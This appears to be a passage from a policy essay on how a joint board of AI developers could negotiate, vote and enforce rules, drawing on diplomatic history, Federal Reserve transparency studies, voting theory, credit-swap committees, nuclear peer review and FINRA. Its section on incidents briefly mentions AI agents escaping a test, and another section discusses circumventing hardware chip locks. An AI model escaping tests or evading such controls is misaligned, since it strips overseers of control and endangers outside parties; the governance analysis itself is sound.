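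The secrecy probably also helped them settle their most dangerous dispute. Large states wanted seats in Congress in proportion to population, while small states wanted an equal vote. In July the delegates narrowly agreed to base seats on population in one chamber and give states equal votes in the other. Madison and several others from large states thought the result unjust but kept working, which would have been harder if voters at home had been reading every speech.

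Elster warns, however, that secrecy can shift talks towards bargaining by threat, and some Philadelphia delegates did make threats. Gunning Bedford of Delaware said the small states might look for a foreign ally if the large ones ignored them. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said their states would not join a union that could stop the import of enslaved people. The convention gave way and barred Congress from prohibiting the trade before 1808. This harmed enslaved people, who had no representatives there to object.

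The delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention kept only their discussions secret. Newspapers printed the proposed constitution within days of the final session, and it could take effect only after elected conventions in nine states approved it. The Massachusetts convention did so by 187 votes to 168, after supporters agreed to recommend amendments. Similar demands elsewhere led to the Bill of Rights. Opponents therefore had a chance to defeat the plan and got it amended, which gave them more reason to accept it. The agreement lasted until 1861, when it broke down over slavery.

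### Camp David, 1978

In September 1978, US President Jimmy Carter brought Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel to Camp David, a guarded retreat in Maryland, for thirteen days. He kept journalists away and had one American spokesman brief them. Sadat and Begin quarrelled so badly in their first meetings that Carter then mostly kept them apart. His team took an American draft from one to the other and revised it more than twenty times. This let each leader accept a proposal from Carter instead of offering a concession himself.

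On the eleventh day of the Camp David talks in September 1978, Sadat prepared to leave, and Carter talked him out of it. If Sadat had announced his departure to reporters, staying would have looked like surrender. Begin's hardest choice was whether to remove Israeli settlements from the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured from Egypt in 1967. He agreed to let the Israeli parliament decide, and it approved the removal by a large majority later that month. The talks succeeded partly because they were private, but also because Egypt wanted its land back, Israel wanted peace with its strongest neighbour, and Carter could offer aid to both.

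One of the summit's two documents led to a peace treaty in March 1979. Israel withdrew from Sinai by April 1982, international observers have monitored the area since, and the treaty is still in force. The other document proposed self-government for the Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, but no Palestinian took part in writing it. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) rejected it, Jordan refused the role the text gave it, and the talks on self-government failed.

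Sadat also faced serious consequences for acting without other Arab governments. The Arab League suspended Egypt in 1979, and Islamist militants whose grievances included the peace assassinated him in 1981. The treaty survived because Egypt's army and his successor, Hosni Mubarak, still preferred it to another war.

Secrecy even caused a dispute between the participants themselves. Carter believed Begin had promised to stop building new West Bank settlements for as long as the self-government talks continued, but Begin said he had promised a three-month pause. They had discussed this late at night and had no agreed text that settled it. A joint body of developers would risk a similar dispute if its members left a private meeting with different memories of what "pause" meant.

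### Oslo, 1993

In early 1993, official Israeli and Palestinian delegations were meeting in Washington under close press coverage and making little progress. Israel refused to negotiate openly with the PLO, although the Palestinian delegates took instructions from it. That January, two Israeli academics began secret talks with PLO officials in Norway. The academics held no government posts, so Israel could have disowned them if the talks had failed or become public. Israeli officials joined in May, once the PLO seemed serious.

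Israel and the PLO formally recognised each other, then signed a Declaration of Principles at the White House in September. This is the clearest of the three examples because public talks in Washington and secret talks in Norway addressed the same conflict at the same time, and only the secret talks produced a deal. The comparison is imperfect, since the PLO's leaders had an interest in holding back the Washington delegates while they negotiated for themselves in Norway.

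Those left out of the agreement were much less willing to accept it. The Palestinian delegates in Washington had not known about the text, and their leader, Haidar Abdel-Shafi, criticised it for not stopping Israeli settlements. The Israeli parliament approved it by only 61 votes to 50. Hamas, which rejected the agreement, carried out suicide bombings, and in November 1995 an Israeli opponent of the accords murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. The negotiators had postponed decisions on Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders. The deadline for resolving these issues passed in 1999 without an agreement, and large-scale violence broke out the next year.

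Secrecy does not explain all of this. A treaty that postpones the hardest questions may fail however people negotiate it, and open talks might have produced nothing. But secrecy left both leaders little time to win over people who could wreck the agreement. The Philadelphia delegates, by contrast, had to persuade many of their opponents before their plan could take effect.

These cases, like the well-known summits, probably make secrecy look more successful than it is, because secret talks that fail may never become public.

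### What changed when the Federal Reserve lost its secrecy

The US Federal Reserve provides better evidence, because it has nearly complete transcripts of the meetings where its Federal Open Market Committee set interest rates, from both before and after it began publishing them. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and had kept typed transcripts. Committee members believed that only the minutes survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the transcripts existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this to new ones.

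Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members stopped disagreeing. They studied what members said in debate because the committee's formal votes are nearly always unanimous or close to it. After 1993, members were less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. An earlier version, from 2004, finds this both for current interest rates and for the committee's official leaning on future ones. In a summary for VoxEU, they add that members often interrupted each other and made unplanned remarks before 1993, but relied more on prepared statements afterward.

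Less disagreement might be worth accepting if members also came better prepared. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to separate the two effects. They used a computer model that sorts words into topics to compare the four years before the change with the four years after. In the first of each meeting's two main parts, members presented their views of the economy, which they could prepare for weeks. In the second, they discussed interest rates after Greenspan had stated his preference, so they had to respond to him and to one another.

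Because the economy and other things also changed in the 1990s, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with people who had about twenty more years of experience at the Fed. Newcomers have more to gain from impressing outsiders, so publication should affect them more.

| Part of the meeting | Measure | Average change after 1993 | Newcomers' change relative to veterans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic outlook | Numbers cited | +53% | +48% |
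| Interest rates | Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Interest rates | Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Interest rates | Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Interest rates | Words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |

In the first part, newcomers cited more data and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests better preparation. In the second part, they made fewer but longer contributions, kept to a narrower range of topics and were slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. The average drop in statements may be overstated, because the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short remarks. The comparison between newcomers and veterans avoids this problem unless editors treated the two groups differently.

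To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how closely members' topics matched what their colleagues discussed later. After 1993, newcomers' topics became better predictors of what the others, including Greenspan, discussed. They conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

That conclusion is less certain than the changes in speech. A member can raise a topic that everyone then discusses and rejects, and neither study shows whether the committee set better interest rates. The evidence on conformity also depends somewhat on the method. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of disagreement to compare newcomers with veterans, the result pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

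Published transcripts also leave out conversations held outside the meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited the other governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. If a joint body of AI developers published every word of its meetings, the chief executives could still do their real bargaining by telephone.

Publication improved the prepared part of the Fed's meetings but made the debate stiffer. This suggests that a board of AI developers could keep some of the benefits of both openness and confidentiality by publishing each member's written assessment of a danger and holding the discussion that follows in private. The Fed never tried this combination, so the evidence for it is indirect.

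Fehrler and Hughes (2018) studied a similar problem in a laboratory experiment, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. Committee members received private clues about the right decision, some more reliable than others, and wanted observers to think their own clues were reliable. They discussed the question and then voted. Observers saw only the decision in some groups, the individual votes in others, and both the votes and the discussion in the rest. Openness made members worse at combining what they knew, although they shared more information than the theory predicted. The experiment could not show the benefit of preparation because participants did not have to work for their clues.

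### Who pays for a private settlement

A deal can suit all the negotiators because the losses fall on someone else. Kucik and Pelc (2016), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, looked for such losses in disputes at the World Trade Organization. A government that complains about another's trade barrier must first hold private consultations, and many disputes end there. Otherwise, a panel can examine the case and publish a ruling. The organisation's rules generally require a country that opens its market to one member to open it equally to the rest.

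Kucik and Pelc examined trade in the products involved in all disputes from 1995 to 2011. They found that complaining countries gained disproportionately compared with other members after early private settlements, but not after public rulings. This advantage was also smaller when other countries took part in the dispute as third parties, although critics of third-party participation say it makes settlement less likely.

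Governments that settle early may differ from those that fight to a ruling, so privacy may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the three founders of the planned Standards Authority could privately agree on a test that fits the methods they already use and present it as a safety standard. Smaller developers such as Cohere would then pay to change their systems. Letting smaller companies observe the talks might slow agreement, but it would make it harder for the founders to shift costs onto them.

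Malis and Smith (2021) find a related danger in a model of diplomacy where a foreign power offers a leader a prestigious visit in return for a concession. This exchange becomes possible when the leader's domestic opponents cannot observe the bargaining, and it always benefits the foreign power. A government could similarly lend its prestige to a joint body in return for favours hidden from the public.

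### Confidential talks and hidden conduct

The evidence that secrecy helps negotiators agree concerns what people say during negotiations. None of it suggests that an agreement lasts longer when the parties can hide what they do afterwards. The compliance condition implies the opposite, because anything members can hide, such as unreleased AI capabilities, lengthens the detection lag.

Successful agreements have often combined private talks with conduct that others could check. Egypt and Israel negotiated in seclusion and then accepted observers in Sinai. Cartel members hid their meetings from the authorities but showed each other their monthly sales. American nuclear plants receive confidential reviews from reviewers who go inside the plant.

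In January 1918, US President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". He soon explained privately that he meant to rule out secret agreements, not confidential discussions, and he did much of his own negotiating at the Paris peace conference in closed meetings.

Secret terms can work. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy's brother Robert privately promised the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. The United States removed them by the following April, and the public did not learn of the promise for years. The Soviet government could rely on the promise partly because it could check whether the missiles had gone. A secret promise by one AI company to another to delay a training run would be much harder to check. It could also mislead other members about what they had to comply with.

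Incidents need different confidentiality rules from bargaining positions. If a company reports that its agents have escaped a test, the other members may respond more candidly in a closed meeting. But the people the agents might attack need to know at once. Hugging Face did not take part in OpenAI's tests in July, and a confidential report to a board of developers would not have protected it.

### The objection from people outside the room

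Jefferson complained to John Adams that the Philadelphia secrecy rule was "so abominable a precedent", and blamed it on the delegates' ignorance of the value of public discussion. His objection is stronger for AI developers because a chief executive answers mainly to a company's directors and shareholders, whereas state legislatures had chosen most of the Philadelphia delegates. If a joint body set its limits too loosely, people who had no vote on them could be harmed, and customers would pay more if it used safety as an excuse to restrict competition.

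In *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, Ferejohn accepts that experts sometimes need closed sessions to make effective policy but warns that participants can abuse the interests of people outside. In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys goes further and defends publicity even when it makes deliberation worse. Pitseys bases this argument on Belgium's state reform of 2010 and 2011, which party leaders negotiated largely behind closed doors. On this view, better discussion among insiders does not make up for the public's inability to question them.

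The usual reply is that a body can keep its discussions private and publish its decisions and reasons afterwards. The Fed now announces its interest rate decisions the same day, releases minutes three weeks later and publishes the transcript after about five years. Outsiders can judge the policy promptly but have to wait for the transcript to judge individual members. Publishing at least its membership and decisions would also keep a joint body from lapsing unnoticed, as DeepMind's ethics board did.

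This reply is weaker when disclosure comes late. The Fed's 2006 transcripts showed that Bernanke and others had played down the danger from risky mortgages, but the public couldn't read them until five years later, after the financial crisis. That would be a very long delay in AI. Published reasons may also differ from the real ones, especially when members know they are writing for the public, though outsiders can still check whether the reasons make sense and whether the members act on them.

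Publication also does little for people who can no longer change the decision. In 1787, the proposed constitution had no force until the states had debated it, so critics could use the text to fight it or demand amendments. A joint body of developers could publish a proposed rule and answer objections before adopting it. It would need an exception for emergencies, when waiting for comments could be more dangerous than acting without them. Emergency rules could expire unless members renewed them after a public review.

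## Which voting rule suits a board whose members can leave?

A board needs a rule for how many members must agree before it acts. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compare voting rules by the burden of reaching a decision and the harm to members who are outvoted. The burden includes the time members spend bargaining and the favours they grant to reluctant colleagues. It rises with the number of votes required, because each member whose vote is needed can hold out for more. The harm from being outvoted falls as more votes are required, and disappears under unanimity. The best rule for a particular kind of decision is the one with the lowest combined burden and harm.

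Buchanan and Tullock were thinking of citizens whose government can make them obey. Members of a joint body can leave, so a low threshold carries the further risk that the losing side will ignore the decision.

### What each threshold lets through

Suppose five developers vote on whether to pause the training of a certain kind of model. Each independently backs a justified pause with probability 0.8 and an unjustified one with probability 0.2.

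| Votes required | Justified pauses that pass | Unjustified pauses that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 33% | 0.03% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 94% | 5.8% |

Unanimity hardly ever imposes a needless pause, but it misses two out of three justified ones. If justified and needless pauses are proposed equally often, moving from unanimity to four of five adds 64 justified pauses for every needless one. Unanimity is therefore the best of these rules only if a needless pause does more than 64 times as much harm as missing a justified one. Moving from four of five to a simple majority of three adds four justified pauses for every needless one, so a simple majority is best unless a needless pause does more than four times as much harm as missing a justified one.

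Developers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because they use similar tests and may rely on the same outside evaluator. Suppose that in half of all cases the five members follow one report, which is right 80 percent of the time. Unanimity then passes 56 percent of justified pauses and a simple majority 87 percent. But every rule, however high its threshold, also passes at least 10 percent of unjustified pauses, because all five members err together when the report is wrong.

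Members' interests also differ in predictable ways. The leading developer loses the most from a pause. If it votes against every pause, a unanimity rule passes none, a four-of-five rule passes 41 percent of justified pauses, and a three-of-five rule passes 82 percent. Developers that lag behind are tempted to vote for every pause to catch up. If two of them do, a three-of-five rule passes 49 percent of unjustified pauses and a four-of-five rule passes 10 percent.

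### When outvoted members can refuse

These percentages refer only to votes, and a vote for a pause achieves little if the outvoted members keep training. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) ask which voting rule is best when nobody can force members to comply. They wanted to explain why bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization require unanimity. Earlier voting theory had trouble explaining this because it assumed that outvoted members obey.

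Maggi and Morelli's 2003 draft sets out the model in full. Members vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part, and no member knows before a vote which side it will be on. If an outvoted member refuses to act, cooperation ends for good. By the compliance condition described earlier, it therefore complies only if future cooperation is worth more to it than refusing once. Under unanimity, members don't need to make this calculation, because the group never asks a member to act against its own interest.

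Suppose each of the five developers gains 6 from a pause it favours, loses 7 from one it opposes, and is equally likely to be on either side. If everyone complied, the best rule would require three votes out of five, since three supporters together gain 18 and two opponents together lose 14. The discount factor in the table applies from one vote to the next.

| Votes required | Average value of a vote to each member | Lowest discount factor at which losers comply |
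|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Four of five | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Five of five | 0.19 | None needed |

A four-of-five rule is harder to sustain than a simple majority. It passes fewer worthwhile pauses, which makes membership less valuable, while an outvoted member still saves 7 by refusing to comply. Maggi and Morelli therefore find no reason to choose a threshold between the ideal majority and unanimity. Members should use the ideal majority if they are patient enough, since otherwise only unanimity is sustainable.

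A board that votes often can sustain majority rule more easily, because the next benefit of membership comes sooner. With a monthly discount factor of 0.97, outvoted members would comply under the three-of-five rule if the board voted every three months, but not if it voted every six.

Majority rule is also easier to sustain when members often agree. If all five developers wanted the same thing in half of the votes, the lowest discount factor at which three-of-five voting works would fall from 0.88 to 0.78. Members that usually agree gain more from staying together, so they have more to lose by defying the occasional vote that goes against them.

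When some decisions matter much more than others, the best arrangement may be to require unanimity for the important ones and a majority for the rest. The European Union does roughly this, deciding most questions by majority but requiring unanimity on foreign policy and the admission of new members. This arrangement is awkward for AI developers. They could settle the format of incident reports by majority, but a pause in training would require unanimity because it has the highest stakes of anything they would vote on.

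If the winners of a vote compensate the losers, majority rule can work even when members care somewhat less about the future (have lower discount factors). The winners have to pay after the losers comply, because a member that has already been paid is just as tempted to refuse to comply as before. This requires winners who are willing to pay once the losers have complied. Compensation also means that a member that favours a pause may vote against it to collect the money. If members care too little about the future, majority rule fails even with compensation, and only unanimity works.

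Maggi and Morelli also find that an organisation may start with unanimity and later switch to a majority as it admits members and becomes more valuable, but never the reverse. The European Union made this change in several policy areas. A joint body of AI developers could do the same if its founders did not use their early vetoes to block the switch.

The model is probably too optimistic about majority rule among AI developers. A developer with a clear lead knows that it will usually lose votes on whether to pause, so it expects to benefit less from future votes than the others do. The model also assumes that members see immediately who has complied, but checking this may take months for a training run. And in the model, a member that stays out of a joint action gains little or nothing from it, whereas a developer that ignores a pause catches up with its rivals or extends its lead, and is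 safer because they have stopped.

That last difference weakens one of the model's penalties. Maggi and Morelli suggest that a group could expel a member that defies a vote, so that the innocent members could keep cooperating. A country expelled from a customs union loses access to its markets, but an AI developer expelled from a joint body could keep training models.

### How unanimity changes informed votes

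Unanimity is the easiest rule to enforce, but it gives each member a reason to hold out. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study negotiators who can announce in advance that they will reject any offer below a certain level. A chief executive could make such an announcement by promising investors that the company will never accept a pause longer than a month. In the model, an announcement binds its maker only with some probability, and under unanimity the bargaining can always settle into a pattern that wastes part of the possible gains.

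Unanimity can also distort the votes of people who all want the right answer. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, consider a juror who privately doubts that the defendant is guilty. If a conviction requires unanimity, the juror's vote changes the verdict only when every other juror votes to convict. The juror may conclude that so many others must have good evidence, and vote to convict too. Since all the jurors can reason this way, a jury that must be unanimous may convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority.

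The same can happen to the five developers. Suppose all five want the right decision, consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, and start out thinking a pause is as likely to be justified as not. One developer's tests find no danger. Its vote matters only if the other four vote for the pause. If they do, and each is voting on its own evidence, the odds are 64 to 1 that the pause is justified, so the developer has good reason to ignore its own tests.

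If everyone did this, the votes would contain no information, so in equilibrium members ignore their own evidence only some of the time. A developer whose tests are reassuring votes for the pause about 56 percent of the time. Under unanimity, the board then passes 63 percent of justified pauses and 11 percent of unjustified ones. Under a simple majority with honest voting, it does better, passing 94 percent of justified pauses and 5.8 percent of unjustified ones.

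Real people partly behave this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people on jury-like decisions. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted these individual votes well but group decisions less accurately.

Defenders of unanimity usually argue that it makes people talk until they agree. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds limited communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the theory of jury voting, and finds that under certain conditions jurors vote according to their evidence and unanimity leads to fewer mistakes than any other rule. But Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, reports that Feddersen doubts unanimity encourages discussion as much as its supporters had assumed.

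Developers face this problem because each has to guess what the others know. A board could remove much of it by showing every member the same test results before the vote. Members would still have different interests, and a developer that wanted to avoid a pause might withhold its most worrying results.

### A committee of rivals whose rulings bind

In the market for credit default swaps, committees of competitors regularly make binding decisions without unanimity. These swaps resemble insurance on bonds. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the company or government that issued the bond defaults. It is often unclear whether a default has happened, for instance when a company persuades its lenders to exchange old debt for new. Since 2009, Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees have decided such questions for the whole market, and there are now five, each for a different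 region.

Each committee has seats for ten dealers, mainly large banks, and five investors, according to the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA, 2024). Some seats are vacant. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* lists seven dealers that vote in every region from April 29, 2026, including JPMorgan and Barclays, and three investors: Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO. The Japanese firm Mizuho also votes as a dealer in four regions, which brings the total there to eleven votes.

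A ruling needs a supermajority of 80 percent, or nine votes when all eleven firms vote, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street*. The eight dealers therefore cannot decide anything without at least one investor, and any three firms can block a ruling. If the committee falls short of 80 percent, the question goes to independent senior figures from the market, as it did when members could not agree whether a government intervention at Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank, had triggered its swaps. This means three members cannot leave a question unanswered by blocking a ruling.

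The committee's rulings bind because the market's standard terms for swaps, the 2014 ISDA Credit Derivatives Definitions, make payment depend on them. A bank that resigned in protest would lose its vote and still owe the money on every swap it had sold. It could try to trade on different terms in future but would struggle to find partners. Clearing houses, which guarantee payment between buyers and sellers, need a single ruling that applies to everyone. Without one, they could not handle these swaps, according to ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2025), in *Strengthening DC Governance*.

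The committees can outvote their members because a bank that leaves is still bound by the rulings. A body of AI developers might not be able to outvote its members in the same way. The committees' decisions are also easier to carry out than a pause, because a ruling settles who owes money to whom and nobody has to monitor a secret activity afterwards.

The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' rules in force in May 2026 dated from September 2018 and were last amended on July 22, 2025 (*DC Rules*, 2025). The committees publish how each firm voted. Since 2012 they have also issued statements after meetings on what they considered and decided, but not necessarily why.

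A 2025 dispute showed how much can depend on the timing of a ruling. On July 28, Ardagh, a European producer of glass and metal packaging, announced a debt reorganisation in which holders of its unsecured notes would exchange them for shares in a new company. Buyers of credit default swaps asked for a ruling almost two months before the plan could take effect. The payout on these swaps depends on the price of the cheapest qualifying debt, and the notes would soon disappear. Mondaq's *Restructuring Credit Event After Ardagh* reports that the outcome allowed swaps to pay out much earlier in a restructuring than the market had expected, and that some traders changed their prices. The article argues for letting buyers settle with whatever replaced the old debt, with safeguards against abuse. In July 2026, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026), which sets the rules, asked a technical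 forum to consider such a change for European companies.

The committees' members trade the swaps that they rule on. According to GlobalCapital's *ISDA Rejects Claims Of Voter Irregularity*, credit traders claimed that some members voted to suit their trading positions instead of the legal merits, and ISDA rejected this. A voting record cannot easily settle the question, because a firm with a large position may sincerely believe the argument that favours it. Since 2016, member firms have had to confirm that they have written policies for their committee work. Requiring votes from both dealers and investors gives some further protection, at least when the two groups have opposite interests. Under the rules for web certificates, the votes of browser makers and certificate issuers are also counted separately. A board of only AI developers would have no second group to act as a check.

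The recent reforms mostly concern who writes the rules. ISDA commissioned an independent review, Linklaters' *DC Review Report* (2024), and then consulted the market, which broadly supported a separate governance body. Respondents also backed adding up to three independent members to the committees, though some objected. The committees voted in July 2025 to create the Governance Committee. Under the plan in ISDA's *CDS Governance Committee Public Consultation* (2025), the new committee can change the rules by an 80 percent vote after consulting the public, but not in ways that could affect a case under way. It has no part in the rulings. The voting members announced for 2026 are still all dealers and investors.

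The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's minutes from February 2026 record complaints that outside review is expensive and adversarial, with opposing "camps" filing long submissions. At that meeting, the Governance Committee discussed letting a committee vote to send a case directly to reviewers instead of waiting for a split vote. In July it asked for draft rules on using confidential documents, because some loans have no public paperwork. Members had worried earlier that using such documents would leave firms outside the committees knowing less than those inside. ISDA and the Governance Committee have chosen S&P Global to administer the committees, and ISDA (2026) says that it neither controls the committees' rules nor takes part in their decisions.

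### A vote to stop or a vote to continue

A voting rule also has to settle whether a question lapses or proceeds when too few members agree. In Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a draft from March, an ordinary question lapses unless a voting member agrees within two business days to take it up. For certain widely traded borrowers, the committee would have to meet without waiting for any member's agreement. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *CDS GC Meeting Minutes 1 December 2025* (2025) mention that, to prevent abuse, only the first question about each borrower might qualify for this automatic meeting.

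The five developers could require four votes to stop a training run, or four votes to let it continue. This choice of default leads to very different results, even with the same probabilities as before and members voting on their own evidence.

| Votes required | Training stops when it should | Training stops when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five to stop | 33% | 0.03% |
| Four of five to stop | 74% | 0.7% |
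| Four of five to continue | 99.3% | 26% |
| Five of five to continue | 99.97% | 67% |

A supermajority rule favors the default because two members can block any change to it, so they can keep training going or keep it stopped, depending on which is the default. Making training stop by default shifts the power to block from the leading developer to its rivals, who may vote against a safe model to catch up. With a simple majority, the default matters only if somebody abstains.

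Stopping training by default is safer on paper than requiring a unanimous vote to stop, but it is harder to enforce. A unanimous vote means every member has agreed to the pause before it begins, whereas under a default stop the board may have to hold back a developer that never agreed to that particular pause. The charter can require training to stop until the board approves it, but a developer that leaves the board will train anyway. The default therefore works only if leaving is worse for the developer than waiting.

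Hardware might provide that penalty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed security processor that would enforce agreed rules on each AI chip. In the basic version, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states, must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chips lock if nobody installs a new one.

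Giving every approver a veto makes it hard for one group to impose rules that serve its own politics, but it lets the approver most willing to take risks block any new restriction. Aarne and Petrie also consider a supermajority. They expect major states to resist it unless each has enough votes to block a change alone, because the others could otherwise pass rules that slow only that state's chips.

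Expiry makes the veto much more powerful. If one approver refuses to sign, all the chips eventually lock, so that approver can demand concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly found a way around the locks could disable everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones. But if one signature is enough, an approver could accept stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If extensions need a majority and there are only three approvers, any two could withhold their signatures to put pressure on the third.

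Aarne and Petrie also discuss accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development could affect everybody and should go ahead only if all the major parties consent. They think this would be more practical if the veto covered only the chips used for research, so that a dispute did not shut down AI services people already relied on. Another fallback would be a restrictive basic set of rules that always permitted small computations. This might make states more willing to do without a veto, but it would be hard to build into the first versions of the technology, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

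## How do joint bodies in other industries make competitors comply?

Other industries have held companies to joint rules for decades, without the proposed chips that lock when their owner breaks a rule. American nuclear plants, stockbrokers and the companies that issue security certificates for websites each have a joint body. A nuclear plant that defied its body could lose its insurance, a stockbroker its right to trade, and a certificate issuer nearly all its customers. This power comes mostly from a federal regulator, a statute or the makers of web browsers, and the bodies themselves have little of it.

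### Confidential reviews of nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found serious failings in management and operator training, and told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it.

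Roughly every two years, INPO sends about twenty reviewers to each plant, including employees of other companies' plants. They watch operators and maintenance crews for about two weeks, then give the owner a confidential report and a grade from 1 (best) to 5. INPO publishes neither. Staff can therefore admit problems without the press reporting them, and reviewers can write bluntly without giving evidence to people who want to sue the owner.

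The chief executives do learn one another's grades. From the 1980s, INPO's president showed them every plant's results, by name, at a closed annual meeting. An executive whose plant had done badly sat among the heads of the others, who had good reason to be angry with him because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and Congress against the whole industry. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to this shared danger. Unlike the owners in Williamson's imaginary restaurant chain, the utilities didn't have to post hostages deliberately, because the shared danger already served as one.

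Insurance also gives utilities a financial reason to comply. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, covers damage to plants and some of the cost of long shutdowns. It insures only INPO members and bases its premiums partly on INPO's grades. The membership condition probably matters more than the premiums, because a higher premium is a modest penalty for a company with a reactor worth billions of dollars, while losing cover would be serious.

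Rees interviewed well over a hundred people, described safety practices before the accident as appalling and concluded that INPO had been a powerful force for change. Some figures support this view. The typical American reactor shut down automatically because of a problem about seven times a year in 1980 and fewer than two times a year by the early 1990s. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, also wrote many new rules in those years, and the accident had frightened the utilities into spending more on safety, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

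INPO's reviewers also missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did the NRC's inspectors. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

### Peach Bottom and the regulator behind INPO

The best test of INPO's power was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. A chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert lists a spill of 25,000 gallons of radioactive water in March 1983 and a $40,000 fine for a valve violation that June. Between 1983 and 1987, the company's violations cost it $485,000 in federal penalties, a trivial amount for the owner of two large reactors. INPO's reviewers also criticised the plant's management during those years, but that had little effect either. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

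INPO then examined the company's plans for recovery. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company blaming its senior management and calling the affair an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The letter soon became public. Within a few months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had taken early retirement. The reactors restarted in 1989 under new managers.

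INPO's opinion had such an effect in 1988, but not in the years before, largely because the reactors were now shut. Philadelphia Electric was paying for replacement electricity and needed the NRC's permission to restart. It would have struggled to persuade the NRC that its managers were fit to run a reactor when the industry's own experts had written that they were not.

The NRC could have kept the plant closed without INPO's help, but a government agency that enforces technical rules is usually reluctant to tell a company whom to employ. INPO could say that the fault lay at the top, and directors could hardly dismiss criticism from people who had run plants themselves. Peach Bottom suggests that confidential peer review finds problems and can identify who is responsible, but that a company determined to ignore the reviewers can do so until somebody else threatens its income.

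The NRC has relied on INPO in turn. In 1985 it held off writing its own training rules because INPO was already accrediting the utilities' training programmes. A federal appeals court decided in 1990 that this was not enough, since Congress had told the NRC to issue binding requirements. INPO also gives the NRC some of its reports on condition that the NRC does not publish them. When a campaign group sued to see them, the same court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret. The public has to trust the NRC to act on these reports, although the NRC also stations its own inspectors at every plant.

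Peer review among countries has been harder to enforce, because no single regulator can close plants worldwide for ignoring it. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, arranges similar reviews around the world. Tokyo Electric was a member, yet its Fukushima plant was badly protected against the 2011 tsunami. The reviews of that time dealt mainly with daily operations, not plant design, so Fukushima does not prove that they failed at their own task. Members later agreed to wider and more frequent reviews.

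### FINRA and the brokers who must belong

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, whose fees and fines fund it. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker that dislikes FINRA's rules can leave only by giving up most of its business.

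When FINRA's predecessor began in 1939, brokers could choose whether to join, but members could refuse outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. Congress had expressly allowed this discrimination, which competition law might otherwise have forbidden. Most firms joined because doing business without the discounts was hard. In 1983 Congress made the remaining firms join.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve nearly every change to FINRA's rules and can amend them itself. On FINRA's board, governors from outside the industry must outnumber the industry's representatives. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* pointed out a weakness in this safeguard, called "composition drift". People who hold public seats may acquire conflicts of interest over time, and the board's attention then shifts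 away from the public's priorities.

FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, and fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, and also ordered the company to pay customers about $12.6 million. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

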